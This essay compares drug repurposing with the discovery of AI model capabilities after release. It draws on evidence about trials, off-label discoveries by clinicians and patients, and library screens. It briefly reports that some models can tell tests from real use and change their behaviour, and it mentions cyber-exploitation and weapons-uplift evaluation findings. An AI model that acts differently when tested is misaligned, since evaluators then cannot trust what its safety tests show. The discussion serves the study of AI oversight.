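# Finding unintended AI capabilities after release: what the history of drug repurposing suggests

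## What drug approval and model release leave unknown

Drug repurposing means establishing a new medical use for an existing drug. It happens partly because researchers test a drug for only one or a few uses before it goes on sale, and doctors then give it to far more people with a far wider range of illnesses. Developers likewise test general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents, before releasing them. Users then get the models to do things that nobody had tested. Many of these things are harmless or useful, but some are dangerous, such as finding ways to break into other people's computer systems.

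Medicine has a longer record of such late discoveries than AI does, so the drug record could serve as a guide. If doctors and patients keep finding drug uses that laboratories missed, users of AI models may also find dangerous capabilities early enough for someone to act. (A capability is something an AI system can do when asked or equipped in some workable way, whether or not it does so by default.) How far this reasoning holds depends first on what regulators and developers know when a product is released.

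### What a regulator approves

Before a company can sell a new prescription drug in the United States, it must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective for a particular use. According to the FDA's *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"*, "safe" means that the agency has found the drug's benefits for that use to outweigh its risks, so a safe drug can still have side effects. The same drug could therefore be approved for a lethal cancer but rejected for headaches.

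The law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug is effective. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm advisory, explains that this means trials with a clear protocol, a suitable control group and precautions against bias, so that reviewers can tell the drug's effect from spontaneous recovery, the placebo effect or wishful observation. The FDA used to ask for two such trials by default. In June 2026 it issued a draft guidance under which one trial is normally enough if other evidence confirms the result, such as trials in a closely related disease or of similar drugs. Prasad and Makary had argued for the change in February in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026), pointing out that the agency has had the legal power to accept a single trial since 1997. If companies respond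 by running one trial instead of two, fewer people may take a drug before approval, though the FDA can still ask for more trials where the safety evidence is limited.

An approved drug comes with a label, a long document for prescribers. The label lists the drug's indications, which are the uses a regulator has approved. *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* (Bodie, 2021), a report for the US Congress, explains that FDA approval is specific to a disease, a population, and a way of packaging and administering the drug.

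Doctors do not have to stay within those limits. The FDA regulates drugs and their manufacturers, while the states regulate doctors, who with few exceptions may prescribe an approved drug for any use they judge appropriate. Off-label use means prescribing an approved drug for a purpose or patient group, or at a dose, that its label does not cover. For example, gabapentin is approved for epileptic seizures and for the nerve pain that follows shingles, but doctors also prescribe it for hot flashes and bipolar disorder. Bodie reports estimates that 12% to 38% of prescriptions from American doctors' offices are off-label, and in cancer treatment the share is more than half. In a 2006 study of office-based doctors, 21% of prescriptions were off-label, and only 27% of those had strong scientific support.

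A missing indication is therefore hard to interpret. A trial may have failed, nobody may have run one, or the manufacturer may have seen that doctors were already prescribing the drug for the new purpose and decided a formal application was not worth the money.

### Who takes part in the trials

Trials before approval include few patients compared with the number who later take the drug. Companies choose the number of trial patients mainly by how many they need to show that the drug works (Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues, *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*, 2013). Detecting rare effects requires many more patients.

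Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, counted the people who had taken each of 498 new medicines before the European Union approved it between 2011 and 2023. The count included healthy volunteers and people who had taken only one dose. The median was 1,787 people for ordinary medicines, 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases, and 9,772 for vaccines. About half of the medicines had been taken by fewer than 1,000 people. The yearly median for all medicines fell from roughly 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017 on, as more new products targeted rare diseases or narrow groups of patients.

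How long people take a drug before approval matters as much as how many people take it. An international guideline from 1994 recommends that, for long-term treatment of conditions that do not threaten life, at least 1,000 people take a drug before approval, 300 of them for six months and 100 for a year. The guideline gives no reasons for these figures. Bouwman and colleagues could confirm that 83 of 154 ordinary medicines for chronic use met the six-month figure. Only 14 clearly fell short, and the public documents contained no usable number for the other 57, so the real compliance rate may be much higher than the 54% they report.

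The same study includes Picato, a gel for a skin condition called actinic keratosis. It won European approval in 2012 after 1,165 people had used it, for three days at most. It was later linked to a higher incidence of skin cancer, and it left the market in 2020. Enrolling more patients in trials of three days' treatment could not have revealed this link without long follow-up.

Trial patients also differ from the people who take the drug later. Abaluck, Agha and Shah (2025), in *Trials Avoid High Risk Patients and Underestimate Drug Harms*, linked American cancer registry data to insurance claims. They used patients' other illnesses, frailty and demographic characteristics to estimate each patient's risk of being hospitalized because of a cancer drug. Starting treatment raised serious adverse events 2.5 times as much for patients at the 90th percentile of risk as for those at the 10th. The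 high-risk patients were four times less likely to enter a trial. Predicted harm was 15% greater across the whole target population than among trial participants, or one extra hospital stay a year for every 25 patients.

Regulators then approve drugs for people whom the trials left out. *Study: FDA more likely to approve drugs for broader populations than EMA, Swissmedic* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes a comparison of labels with pivotal trials for 263 drugs, led by Kerstin Vokinger of the University of Zurich. American, European and Swiss labels all tended to cover broader populations than the trials had, most of all in patients' general fitness. So even doctors who follow the label often treat patients unlike anyone in the trial.

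### What a developer tests before release

A drug label lists the uses for which the manufacturer has shown that the drug works. An AI model has no such list. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which accompanied the September release of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, refers readers to a policy on prohibited uses. Customers may use the model for anything the policy doesn't prohibit, and the developer has tested only a small part of those uses.

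The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as training a model, freezing it, evaluating it and deploying it. Training sets the model's weights, the many numbers that determine how it responds. The weights then stay fixed, even as people use the model, until the developer makes a new version. Evaluators and users therefore work with the same model, much as trial patients and later patients take the same drug.

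Anthropic's evaluations covered seven areas, including catastrophic risks, cyberattacks, the model's response to harmful requests, and whether it behaves as its developer intends. The company ran most of the tests itself and brought in outside testers for some. To measure the model's full abilities, it often tested the model without safeguards, since refusals would hide what it could do. Several results were still uncertain. Anthropic concluded that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one, a view it held "with some uncertainty". In a test of automated influence campaigns, a version of the model scored within the range that the company associates with a higher level of danger. Anthropic classed this result as inconclusive because the targets were simulated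 people and the test had become too easy to tell strong models apart.

One successful test proves that a capability exists, but failed tests are much weaker evidence that it doesn't. Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 1* gives the example of a hundred tests meant to make a model lie. A single lie would show that the model can lie, whereas a hundred honest answers would show only that it did not lie in those hundred situations. If those situations were a random sample of real use, a model that lied in 3% of conversations would still have about a 5% chance of passing all hundred tests, and it would lie about 30,000 times in a million conversations. In practice the sample is not random, because evaluators write the questions, and a small change of wording can produce a different answer.

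Some models make the sampling problem worse in a way that drugs cannot. They can distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour to match, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (AAP, 2026), a press release for the second International AI Safety Report.

A model may also fail a test because the tester did not know how to get its best performance. Getting a model to show a capability it already has is called elicitation, and the simplest method is prompting, which means choosing what to write to the model. A user can turn a failure into a success by supplying worked examples, breaking the task into parts or asking the model to check its own answer.

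Scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory or a sequence of steps, extends the model's abilities further. A program that could only produce text can now search the web, run code and try again after an error. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for its model GPT-6 Astra states that "with the right tools and access", the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them. Developers can also add scaffolding after releasing a model. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card about Dots, always-on agents that run on the already released model.

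Unlike prompting and scaffolding, fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on new data, perhaps a few thousand examples of one kind of task. The result is partly a new product, more like a drug whose molecule a chemist has modified than an existing drug prescribed for a new use. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so people can fine-tune it entirely outside the developer's control.

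Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) observed in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* that users had discovered many capabilities only after release, by prompting a model or connecting it to other software. They wanted outside testers to look for these capabilities before release, "stretching" a model to find the upper limit of its abilities as well as running standard checks. They also noted how little time there was for this testing. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, was evaluated for six months before release, whereas new drugs can be evaluated for several years.

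### From exposure to report

For anyone to learn of an unknown property from ordinary use, several things must happen in turn. Someone has to use the product, the property has to show, someone has to recognise it for what it is, and that person has to tell somebody who can act. A simple model multiplies these together:

**expected reports = exposures × chance that the property shows × chance that someone recognises it × chance that they report it**

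Each chance is conditional on the previous step. An exposure can be a patient taking a drug or a person using an AI model, and the property can be a harm, a benefit or a capability.

If a drug effect shows in 1 of 10,000 patients (all figures here are illustrative), the expected number of cases in a trial of 3,000 patients is 0.3, and the chance of seeing even one is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 26%. The chance drops to 16% with the 1,787 people studied for the median European medicine, and to 3% with the 333 studied for the median orphan medicine. About three times out of four, the 3,000-patient trial would end without a single case, and its investigators would have no reason to suspect the effect.

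If a million people then take the drug, the effect appears about 100 times. It looks like an ordinary illness, so doctors may rarely connect it with the drug. If they do so in 1 of 50 cases and report 1 in 10 of the cases they recognise, they will on average recognise two cases and file 0.2 reports. The chance that the authorities receive any report is about 18%.

A million users would produce 0.2 expected reports, fewer than the 0.3 from the trial's 3,000 patients if trial staff recorded every case and correctly blamed the drug, which is a generous assumption. Wide use produces far more cases, but most of them can go unrecorded. The drug would need five million users to produce one expected report. One million would be enough if doctors either recognised 1 case in 10 or reported half of the cases they recognised.

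The multiplication uses an average chance of a property showing, but that chance can vary widely between people. A side effect may occur mainly in frail patients, who rarely enter trials. Especially for AI, the type of user can matter more than the number of users. A capability may never appear in a million casual conversations but appear every time for one programmer who has built the right scaffolding.

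### The argument from drugs to AI

The case for learning about dangerous AI capabilities from use, on the model of medicine, runs as follows:

1. Testing before release tries few uses.
2. Wide use tries many more, and the people doing it know things that the testers do not.
3. So people discover much of what a product can do only after its release.
4. Dangerous uses come to light through the same channels as useful ones.
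5. So by watching how people use a product, developers and governments can learn of dangerous uses before serious harm occurs.

Parts of this are common in writing on AI policy. The Centre for Future Generations argues that users will inevitably find capabilities that engineers never thought to look for, and cites Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that some of a model's abilities are discovered only once a million people have it. The think tank concludes that governments should rely less on testing and consider other tools, such as liability law and controls on hardware. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) takes much the same view of testing but proposes something closer to the fifth premise, a public system that collects reports of failures, misuse and unexpected behaviour so that regulators and companies can respond quickly.

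The first two premises mostly concern the exposures in the multiplication above, and who does the exposing. The fourth assumes that people recognise and report a dangerous use about as readily as a helpful one. The formula omits time, but the fifth premise includes it because a report is useful only if it arrives before the harm.

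## New drug uses found by clinicians and patients

The argument from drugs to AI assumes that people who use a product find things its testers missed. For drugs, the most direct evidence is a count of who found new uses for drugs approved in a single year. *The Major Role of Clinicians in the Discovery of Off-Label Drug Therapies* (DeMonaco, Ali and von Hippel, 2005) traced the new uses of 29 drugs over the five years after the FDA approved them in 1998. All 29 had active ingredients new to the American market.

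### Twenty-nine drugs from 1998

The researchers got their list of new uses from Micromedex, a commercial reference work that describes both approved and unapproved uses of drugs. They searched the medical literature from January 1999 to December 2003, along with American patents, for the first report of each use. They then contacted the people who wrote those reports to ask whether the idea was theirs and how they came to it.

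The researchers used the replies and the articles to sort the uses into two groups. A use counted as a field discovery if clinicians found it while treating patients, independently of company or university research, and as a central discovery if company or university researchers found it or helped to find it. Mixed cases therefore counted as central even if a doctor noticed the effect first, so the count of field discoveries is conservative. Discoveries by doctors at teaching hospitals are harder to classify because these doctors may both treat patients and do research.

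The final version of the study, published in 2006, attributes 82 of 143 new uses (57%) to field discovery. The 2005 working paper attributed 85 of 144 (59%) to it.

The researchers counted new uses for 22 of the 29 drugs. Thalidomide alone had 36 new uses, 32 of them field discoveries, according to the working paper's breakdown by drug. Clinicians found 53 of the new uses for the other drugs, or about half.

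Companies sold thalidomide as a sedative in the late 1950s and withdrew it in the early 1960s, after it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. In 1964 Jacob Sheskin, a doctor in Jerusalem, gave it to a leprosy patient who could not sleep and found that it also relieved a painful inflammation that leprosy can cause. The FDA approved thalidomide for that inflammation in 1998. American doctors who began prescribing it then could draw on more than thirty years of publications, which may help explain why they found so many uses so quickly.

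Like thalidomide, the antidepressant citalopram was already in use before the FDA approved it in 1998. It had been on sale in Denmark since 1989, according to *Did Serendipity Contribute to the Discovery of New Antidepressant Drugs?* (López-Muñoz, D’Ocón and colleagues, 2025). So the five years that DeMonaco and colleagues studied were not always a drug's first five years in use, and a drug that was new everywhere might have gained fewer new uses in that time.

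The 57% is also less precise than it looks. If the 143 uses were independent, the usual margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way, but a quarter of them concern a single drug, so the real margin is wider. 1998 may also have been an unusual year. Only 32% of the authors answered the survey, so the researchers had to classify most uses from the articles alone. They also relied on one reference work, so they missed any use that its editors had overlooked or that nobody had published. The authors who replied mentioned seven other discoveries they had never published.

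Even if doctors in ordinary practice found only half of the new uses, they would have found as many as companies and universities did with their research programmes. But organised research would still have found the other half, so the study gives no reason to leave discovery to users.

### Why doctors find uses that companies miss

Eric von Hippel, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long studied products that users invent or improve. He distinguishes users, who benefit from an innovation by using it, from producers, who benefit by selling it. A doctor who finds that a drug helps with a second condition can treat patients better the same day. A manufacturer gains only if it sells more of the drug, and American rules forbid it to advertise the new use until it has run new trials and won approval.

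In von Hippel's theory, the most inventive users are "lead users", who face a need before most of the market does and stand to gain a great deal from a solution. A doctor whose patient has tried every standard treatment without success fits this description well, as does a doctor who treats children, who often have few approved options.

Doctors also have local knowledge, such as which other illnesses a patient has, which drugs the patient is already taking and what happened after the last change of dose. Much of this never reaches a manufacturer, and passing it on would be slow and expensive. A company would have to guess which combination of drug and illness was worth a trial, whereas a doctor may see one in a patient.

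Finally, doctors together run a huge number of small, unplanned experiments. Whenever a doctor gives a drug to a patient who has a second illness, the prescription also tests the drug on that illness. This requires almost nothing extra, because the patient needed the drug anyway. Only a few of these experiments reveal anything useful.

The discovery of a new use for propofol, a drug for inducing anaesthesia, illustrates these advantages. Anaesthetists often control pain by giving morphine near the spinal cord, which can cause intense itching that the usual drugs do little to relieve. *Market failure in the diffusion of clinician-developed innovations* (von Hippel, DeMonaco and de Jong, 2017) reports that one patient with this itching happened to receive propofol, in a dose too small to cause sleep, and said the itching had stopped at once. The anaesthetists repeated the treatment on other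 patients with the same result and published it in 1992.

This discovery was easy because the effect was immediate, the patient could describe it, and the doctor in charge knew what caused the itching and how hard it was to treat. Many other patients had the same side effect, so further cases soon followed. An effect that took five years to appear, or that only lowered the risk of a later illness, would have had none of these advantages.

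Von Hippel's account helps explain how doctors find new uses for drugs. More patients mean more exposures, and a doctor's local knowledge raises the chance that someone recognises an effect. A pressing need also makes doctors more willing to try an unproven use. But none of this gives a doctor much reason to tell anyone outside the hospital.

### Discoveries that stay in the clinic

In May 2014, von Hippel and his colleagues posted a survey on Sermo, an online community with 270,000 American doctors. It asked doctors whether they had ever discovered a valuable off-label use that was new as far as they knew. Of the 1,008 who started the survey, 382 said yes. Doctors with something to report had more reason to take part, and nobody checked whether the uses were new or worked, so the survey does not show that 38% of doctors have made such a discovery.

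The 309 doctors who completed the survey mostly worked outside research, with 81% in community practices and only 14% in academic hospitals. Two-thirds had told local colleagues about their discovery. But 78% had neither presented it at a hospital conference, regional meeting or national meeting nor published it in a journal, the four things the survey counted as efforts to spread it. Only about 5% had published an article, and they spent an average of 183 unpaid hours on it.

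One might expect doctors to keep quiet about small discoveries and announce large ones. Instead, they made about as much effort for both:

| Doctor's own rating of the discovery | Share of discoveries | Average number of the four activities |
|---|---|---|
| Minor benefit over existing drugs | 27% | 0.27 |
| Moderate benefit | 51% | 0.24 |
| Major benefit | 22% | 0.33 |

Von Hippel and colleagues call this a market failure, because the doctor who publishes spends the time while other doctors and their patients get nearly all the benefit. The doctors' own reasons partly fit this account. 23% objected to spending unpaid personal time, 19% said they had no time to inform others, and 16% doubted that they could get access to journals or conferences. But the most common reason, given by 47%, was that they wanted more supporting evidence first. That is a good reason not to publish, and it suggests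 that some of the unpublished discoveries would have failed a proper test.

The time required still seems to matter a great deal. When the survey offered a choice of possible channels, 71% of the doctors said they would use a 30-minute online form addressed to other physicians. Only 27% said they would write for a section of an existing journal, which would take an estimated 24 to 100 hours. Some doctors who chose the form might not fill it in, but the gap between the two options is large.

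These results also suggest that the 57% may be too low. Doctors in academic hospitals did more to spread their discoveries than other doctors, perhaps because publications help their careers. Researchers in companies and universities presumably have similar motives, so a count based on published reports would miss clinicians' discoveries more often than theirs. If even a modest share of the unpublished discoveries are real, clinicians find more than 57% of new uses, though many of their discoveries never reach anyone who could confirm them.

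The importance of a discovery made little difference to whether doctors formally reported it, which is worrying for AI. Use can bring dangerous capabilities to light only if people pass on what they find. Most of these doctors made no formal effort to announce their discoveries, even though the discoveries were beneficial and the doctors had little to fear from announcing them.

### Patients who noticed first

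Patients sometimes notice a new effect before their doctors do. According to von Hippel and colleagues, the cosmetic use of botulinum toxin (Botox) began when a patient receiving it for an unrelated medical problem noticed a change in appearance, which the patient's doctors then studied.

Sildenafil (Viagra) is probably the most famous drug with a new use found through patients, but it falls outside this section because the discovery came before the drug was on sale. Sahragardjoonegani, Beall and colleagues (2021), in *Repurposing existing drugs for new uses*, cite it as a drug whose new use emerged "fortuitously through patient experience". Philippidis, an editor at *Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News*, recounts that Pfizer's chemists made the compound in 1989 to treat chest pain and high blood pressure. In phase I trials, the first small trials in people, it did little for either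 but helped men to maintain erections. Pfizer changed its plans and launched the drug in 1998 for erectile dysfunction. The discovery was therefore a success for testing before release, in which investigators could follow up an effect they had not been looking for.

Amantadine is a better example of discovery after release. The FDA approved it in 1966 for preventing influenza. *Medical Management of Parkinson's Disease* describes how, in 1968, a 58-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease reported that her symptoms had eased while she was taking it against flu. The neurologist Robert Schwab and his colleagues then tried the drug on 163 patients, with positive results that they published in 1969. The FDA approved it for Parkinson's disease in 1973 (Danysz, Dekundy and colleagues, 2021, *Amantadine*).

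This account has early support, which matters because stories of lucky discoveries tend to be embellished in retelling. *A Qualitative and Quantitative Evaluation of Amantadine* (Walker, Albers and colleagues, 1972), written only a few years after the event, also traces Schwab's work to a single patient's report. *Drug repurposing strategies of relevance for Parkinson's disease* (Fletcher, Kaminski and colleagues, 2021) dates the episode to the early 1960s, which would place the discovery before the drug's approval, but the 1968 date fits better with Schwab's publication in 1969.

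How well amantadine treats Parkinson's disease is uncertain. In early trials about half of the patients improved, but the benefit peaked in the first week and was usually brief. In 2001 a review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, examined six controlled trials and found insufficient evidence that the drug worked for the disease. The patient's report still led to a lasting use, though not quite the one she had noticed. Doctors now use amantadine mainly to treat the involuntary movements that can follow long treatment with levodopa, the standard Parkinson's drug.

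A more recent case is Nuedexta, a combination of dextromethorphan and quinidine. The FDA had approved it for pseudobulbar affect, a condition in which people laugh or cry uncontrollably. Some patients taking it had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles. They reported unexpected improvements in speaking, swallowing and managing saliva.

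In *Enhanced Bulbar Function in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* (2017), Smith, Pioro and colleagues tested these reports in a trial with 60 ALS patients. Each patient was to take Nuedexta and a placebo for about a month each, in random order, without knowing which was which. The main measure was a questionnaire on speech, swallowing and saliva, scored from 21 (no symptoms) to 112. The average score was 53.5 on Nuedexta and 59.3 on the placebo, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

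Timed tests gave a weaker result. Patients read 107 words a minute on the drug and 103 on the placebo, and they swallowed water about a second faster on the drug, but differences of this size could easily arise by chance. Scores did improve on a standard scale that staff use to rate patients' speech, swallowing and saliva. *The Current State and Future Directions of Swallowing Care* concludes that patients may notice a minor improvement but that it is unclear whether the drug really helps them swallow. *Current and emerging therapeutic strategies for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, a review from January 2026, still describes the evidence as preliminary.

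The difference between the questionnaire and timed-test results has at least two possible explanations. Patients may feel small improvements that a short timed test misses. Or, because the drug also reduced their uncontrolled laughing and crying, some may have guessed when they were taking it and rated their speech more generously. The trial cannot fully separate these explanations, although patients without pseudobulbar affect also improved.

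In both cases the patients already had a second illness, lived with its symptoms every day and could feel a change within days or weeks. Patients are well placed to notice such effects, but they could hardly notice that a drug had lowered their risk of a stroke ten years later. Fletcher and colleagues add another case from Parkinson's disease, in which doctors first observed the effect of the epilepsy drug zonisamide in a single patient. But they regard such discoveries as exceptions and say researchers more often find candidates by comparing the records of many patients.

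### Collecting what patients report

Individual reports could be more useful if someone collected them. Smith and colleagues took a small step in this direction when they first checked their questionnaire on 122 ALS patients they recruited through a social networking site. France went much further with baclofen, a muscle relaxant that some doctors were prescribing for alcohol dependence.

The French scheme followed a discovery by Olivier Ameisen, a French physician who was himself dependent on alcohol. He had tried the available medicines without lasting success. *GABAB receptor ligands for the treatment of alcohol use disorder* describes how he then treated himself with baclofen. He began with the conventional dose of 30 milligrams a day and gradually increased it to 270, when his craving disappeared. That dose made him sleepy, so he reduced it to 120, with 40 more at stressful times, and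 reported that this kept the craving under control.

Before Ameisen tried baclofen, studies in rats had suggested that it reduces drinking, and a small trial in people had reported benefits in 2000, as *Baclofen in the treatment of alcohol use disorder* explains. A controlled trial by the same group also found benefits in 2002. Ameisen contributed the dose, nine times the usual one, and a personal account of how it had helped him. Few trial committees would have let a volunteer take that dose with so little evidence for it.

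In March 2014 the French drug safety agency allowed doctors to prescribe baclofen for alcohol dependence at up to 300 milligrams a day, with the dose adjusted to each patient. *Baclofen in alcohol use disorder* (De Beaurepaire and Rolland, 2022) analysed the records that the scheme had gathered by March 2017. The records covered 6,939 people and included how much each person drank, how strong their craving was and which side effects they had.

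A collection of this kind can show how people use a drug and what side effects they have, but not, by itself, whether the drug works. Everyone in it received baclofen, and people who seek treatment for drinking often cut down anyway. Controlled trials have had mixed results. *Off-label and investigational drugs in the treatment of alcohol use disorder* describes a trial of 320 patients with a target dose of 180 milligrams a day. Baclofen reduced craving but did not significantly increase abstinence. A trial in Berlin with only 56 patients, which allowed doses of up to 270 milligrams a day, had a clearly positive result. Other studies have linked baclofen to additional hospital stays and deaths.

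### How much was luck

About 60% of the authors who answered DeMonaco and colleagues' survey said they had reasoned from the drug's pharmacology, or how it acts on the body. For example, a doctor who knows that a drug suppresses a certain immune reaction may try it in another disease that involves the same reaction. Only 11% credited serendipity, although the cases of propofol and amantadine make discovery look like a matter of luck.

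These percentages are based on few people. Even if the researchers had written to a different author for every use, a 32% response rate would mean only about 46 replies, and 11% of those is five. People also tend to remember their discoveries as more logical than they were, and journals encourage them to write that way. The full story of propofol's lucky start came from the first author's reply to a later enquiry about the discovery.

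Many discoveries combine luck and planning, so López-Muñoz and colleagues consider each stage separately. They call a discovery purely serendipitous only if nobody was looking for any of the effects involved. In a partly serendipitous discovery, an accident may lead to planned research, or a drug developed for one purpose may later be found by accident to do something else. If researchers were looking for the effect from the beginning, the discovery was not serendipitous.

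The team applied this scheme to 20 antidepressants, from fluoxetine (Prozac) onwards. Eighteen came from deliberate research throughout, and none was purely serendipitous. The other two, moclobemide and ketamine, involved both deliberate research and accident. Chemists made moclobemide while looking for drugs to lower blood fats, and tests in rats unexpectedly showed that it blocked an enzyme that older antidepressants also block. Its makers then deliberately developed it for depression. Ketamine's makers deliberately developed it as an anaesthetic, and according to López-Muñoz and colleagues its effect on depression was later discovered in people who were taking it illegally.

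Ketamine's history is more complicated than this classification suggests. The same article dates the start of scientific interest in ketamine as an antidepressant to the 1970s, the drug's recreational popularity to the mid-1990s, and the first pilot study in depressed patients to 2000. It is hard to say how much the later researchers owed to drug users and how much to the earlier work. López-Muñoz and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on what discoverers chose to write in their articles and memoirs.

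Most of these 20 histories describe how companies created a drug, so we can't use them to estimate how often clinicians find further uses by accident. But the distinction is also useful for clinical discoveries. Like ketamine, propofol and amantadine were developed for one purpose, and an unplanned observation revealed another. In both cases, the doctors then deliberately tested the effect on more patients, and without those tests the first observation would have remained an anecdote.

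Definitions also explain why estimates of luck's role differ so much. Philippidis reports a count by researchers in New Zealand, who attributed 84 of 1,437 drugs on the market, or 5.8%, to serendipity. Of these, 53 came from clinical settings and 31 from laboratories. Including all the drugs that chemists later derived from those 84 raised the share to 24%, but that figure measures the influence of lucky discoveries rather than how often they happened.

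The comparison with AI depends a good deal on whether clinicians find new drug uses mostly by reasoning or by accident. If they reason from published pharmacology, researchers with the same knowledge could often reach the same idea without waiting for a patient, whereas there may be no substitute for millions of patients if most finds are accidental. The survey suggests that reasoning is more common, but it had too few replies to show by how much.

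### Whether the new uses work

A new use listed in a reference work may not be a good one. DeMonaco and colleagues counted discoveries without requiring that later trials confirm them, and a published discovery may begin with a handful of patients. The 2006 study of office-based doctors also found that most off-label prescribing lacked strong support.

Sahragardjoonegani and colleagues point out that regulators usually either have not reviewed the studies behind an off-label use or have found them unconvincing. They give the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine as a warning. In 2020, doctors seemed to have found within weeks that it worked against Covid-19, and they prescribed it widely before large trials showed that it did not help patients in hospital.

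Formal approval also doesn't thoroughly separate the good discoveries from the bad, because many uses that clinicians find remain neither confirmed nor refuted. The same researchers examined 197 drugs that the FDA had approved since 1997 and that later faced competition from generic copies. Only 64, about a third, gained a new indication after approval. The chance of gaining one fell almost to zero once generic copies were on sale, when a manufacturer could no longer expect to recover the cost of a trial.

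A doctor learns little from seeing one patient improve, but an AI user who gets a model to do something once has proved that it can, and anyone with access to the same model can try to repeat the result. The AI user's advantage is smaller for capabilities that depend on how people respond. To find out whether a model can change voters' minds or help a novice make a weapon, researchers need a comparison group, as they do for a drug.

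## New drug uses found by systematic screening

Company and university researchers found, or helped to find, the other 43% of the new uses that DeMonaco and colleagues counted. They can search for new uses without waiting for a patient to improve unexpectedly, by testing thousands of drugs on cells, reasoning from what a drug does in the body, or having a computer compare every drug with every disease. If such searches could find most hidden uses, we would have less reason to rely on widespread use to show what a product can do.

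### Testing a library of approved drugs

A library screen runs the same laboratory test, or assay, on every drug in a collection. The National Center for Advancing Translational Sciences (NCATS), part of the US National Institutes of Health, keeps a collection for this purpose. NCATS's scientific director, Matt Hall, said at a public meeting in August 2026 that it contains every approved small-molecule drug from the United States, Europe and Japan, just under 3,000 in all (transcript in Reagan-Udall Foundation, *Drug Repurposing*, 2026). Small molecules include the active ingredients of most pills but not antibodies or vaccines.

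*A high throughput screening assay for inhibitors of SARS-CoV-2 pseudotyped particle entry* shows how a screen works. The researchers wanted drugs that stop the Covid-19 virus from entering cells, so they made particles that carry the virus's spike protein but can't reproduce. They tested 2,678 drugs from the NCATS collection at four concentrations each and measured whether the particles still got into human cells. A parallel test identified drugs that merely poisoned the cells. The researchers then retested the hits at 11 concentrations and on particles carrying another virus's protein. A drug that blocks both kinds of particle probably has a general effect on the cell or the assay.

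Researchers can run such a screen without a theory of why a drug should work. Christopher Austin, the centre's director at the time, wrote in *Repurposing Challenges* in 2020 that the hope had been to "systematize serendipity". By then researchers had screened the collection in over 200 disease assays, but none of the hits had reached regulatory approval or routine use. Some hits were too recent to have got that far, but most of those from the first ten years had stopped at the initial result or at tests in animals, and only a few had reached early clinical trials.

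In his 2026 talk, Hall described some later progress but mentioned no approval that came from the library. He credited the centre's partnerships as a whole with five drug approvals in 14 years. A screen of a separate library of cancer drugs found six that killed many cell lines from one genetic type of glioblastoma, a brain cancer. One has since shown promise in a clinical trial, and the FDA has given it fast-track status.

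Another NCATS screen shows that an assay can mislead even when it uses patients' cells. Researchers tested the approved drugs on cells from several people with Sanfilippo syndrome, a rare inherited disease, and found three hits. A doctor prescribed one to a patient, who seems to have benefited, but the drug did not work on cells from other patients with exactly the same disease.

### From a screen to two patients

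A screen identified the antibiotic nitroxoline as a possible treatment for infection with *Balamuthia mandrillaris*, and the drug was later officially recommended. Heather Stone, a policy analyst at the FDA, described this example at the same meeting. *Balamuthia* is an amoeba that can infect the brain, and it then kills more than 95% of patients. Doctors have reported fewer than 200 cases, and they treat the infection with six or seven highly toxic drugs.

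Joe DeRisi, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, had seen what happened to a patient who died of an infection with the amoeba *Balamuthia mandrillaris*. He screened thousands of American and European drugs for any that would kill it. In laboratory results published in 2018, nitroxoline looked very promising. European doctors had prescribed the drug for urinary infections for more than 50 years, but nobody had known that it worked against amoebae.

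A couple of years later, a patient with the infection was in multi-organ failure in a San Francisco hospital, partly because of the toxic drugs. A doctor there decided to try nitroxoline. The drug isn't approved in the United States, so she needed emergency permission from the FDA, and the shipment took 45 days. The patient recovered and went home.

About two years later, the mother of a girl dying of the same infection contacted everyone named in the published report. Stone answered the phone and helped arrange a supply of the drug. It reached the girl within 48 hours, and she also recovered. Her doctor never reported the case to CURE ID, a government website that collects such cases, but her mother did.

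The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its advice only after this second case, and now recommends nitroxoline for all patients infected with free-living amoebae.

Two recoveries without a comparison group are normally weak evidence, but they count for more when few patients survive. If each patient had a 5% chance of surviving without the drug, both would survive by luck once in 400 times. This calculation overstates the evidence, because people are more likely to hear about survivors than about patients who took the drug and died. Stone estimates that about half of patients respond, which would still be a great improvement.

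Before the screen, doctors had no reason to try a urinary antibiotic on a brain amoeba. But the screen could not show that the drug would reach the infection in a living brain at a dose the patient could tolerate.

### Reasoning from mechanisms and publications

Researchers can also reason from a drug's mechanism, or how it acts on the body, as did many of the discoverers in DeMonaco and colleagues' survey. Most drugs attach to particular molecules, called targets, and the same target may be involved in several diseases. NCATS tried this approach with compounds that companies had found safe in people but had never brought to market. The programme led to many partnerships and clinical trials, but as of 2020 Austin knew of no resulting approvals.

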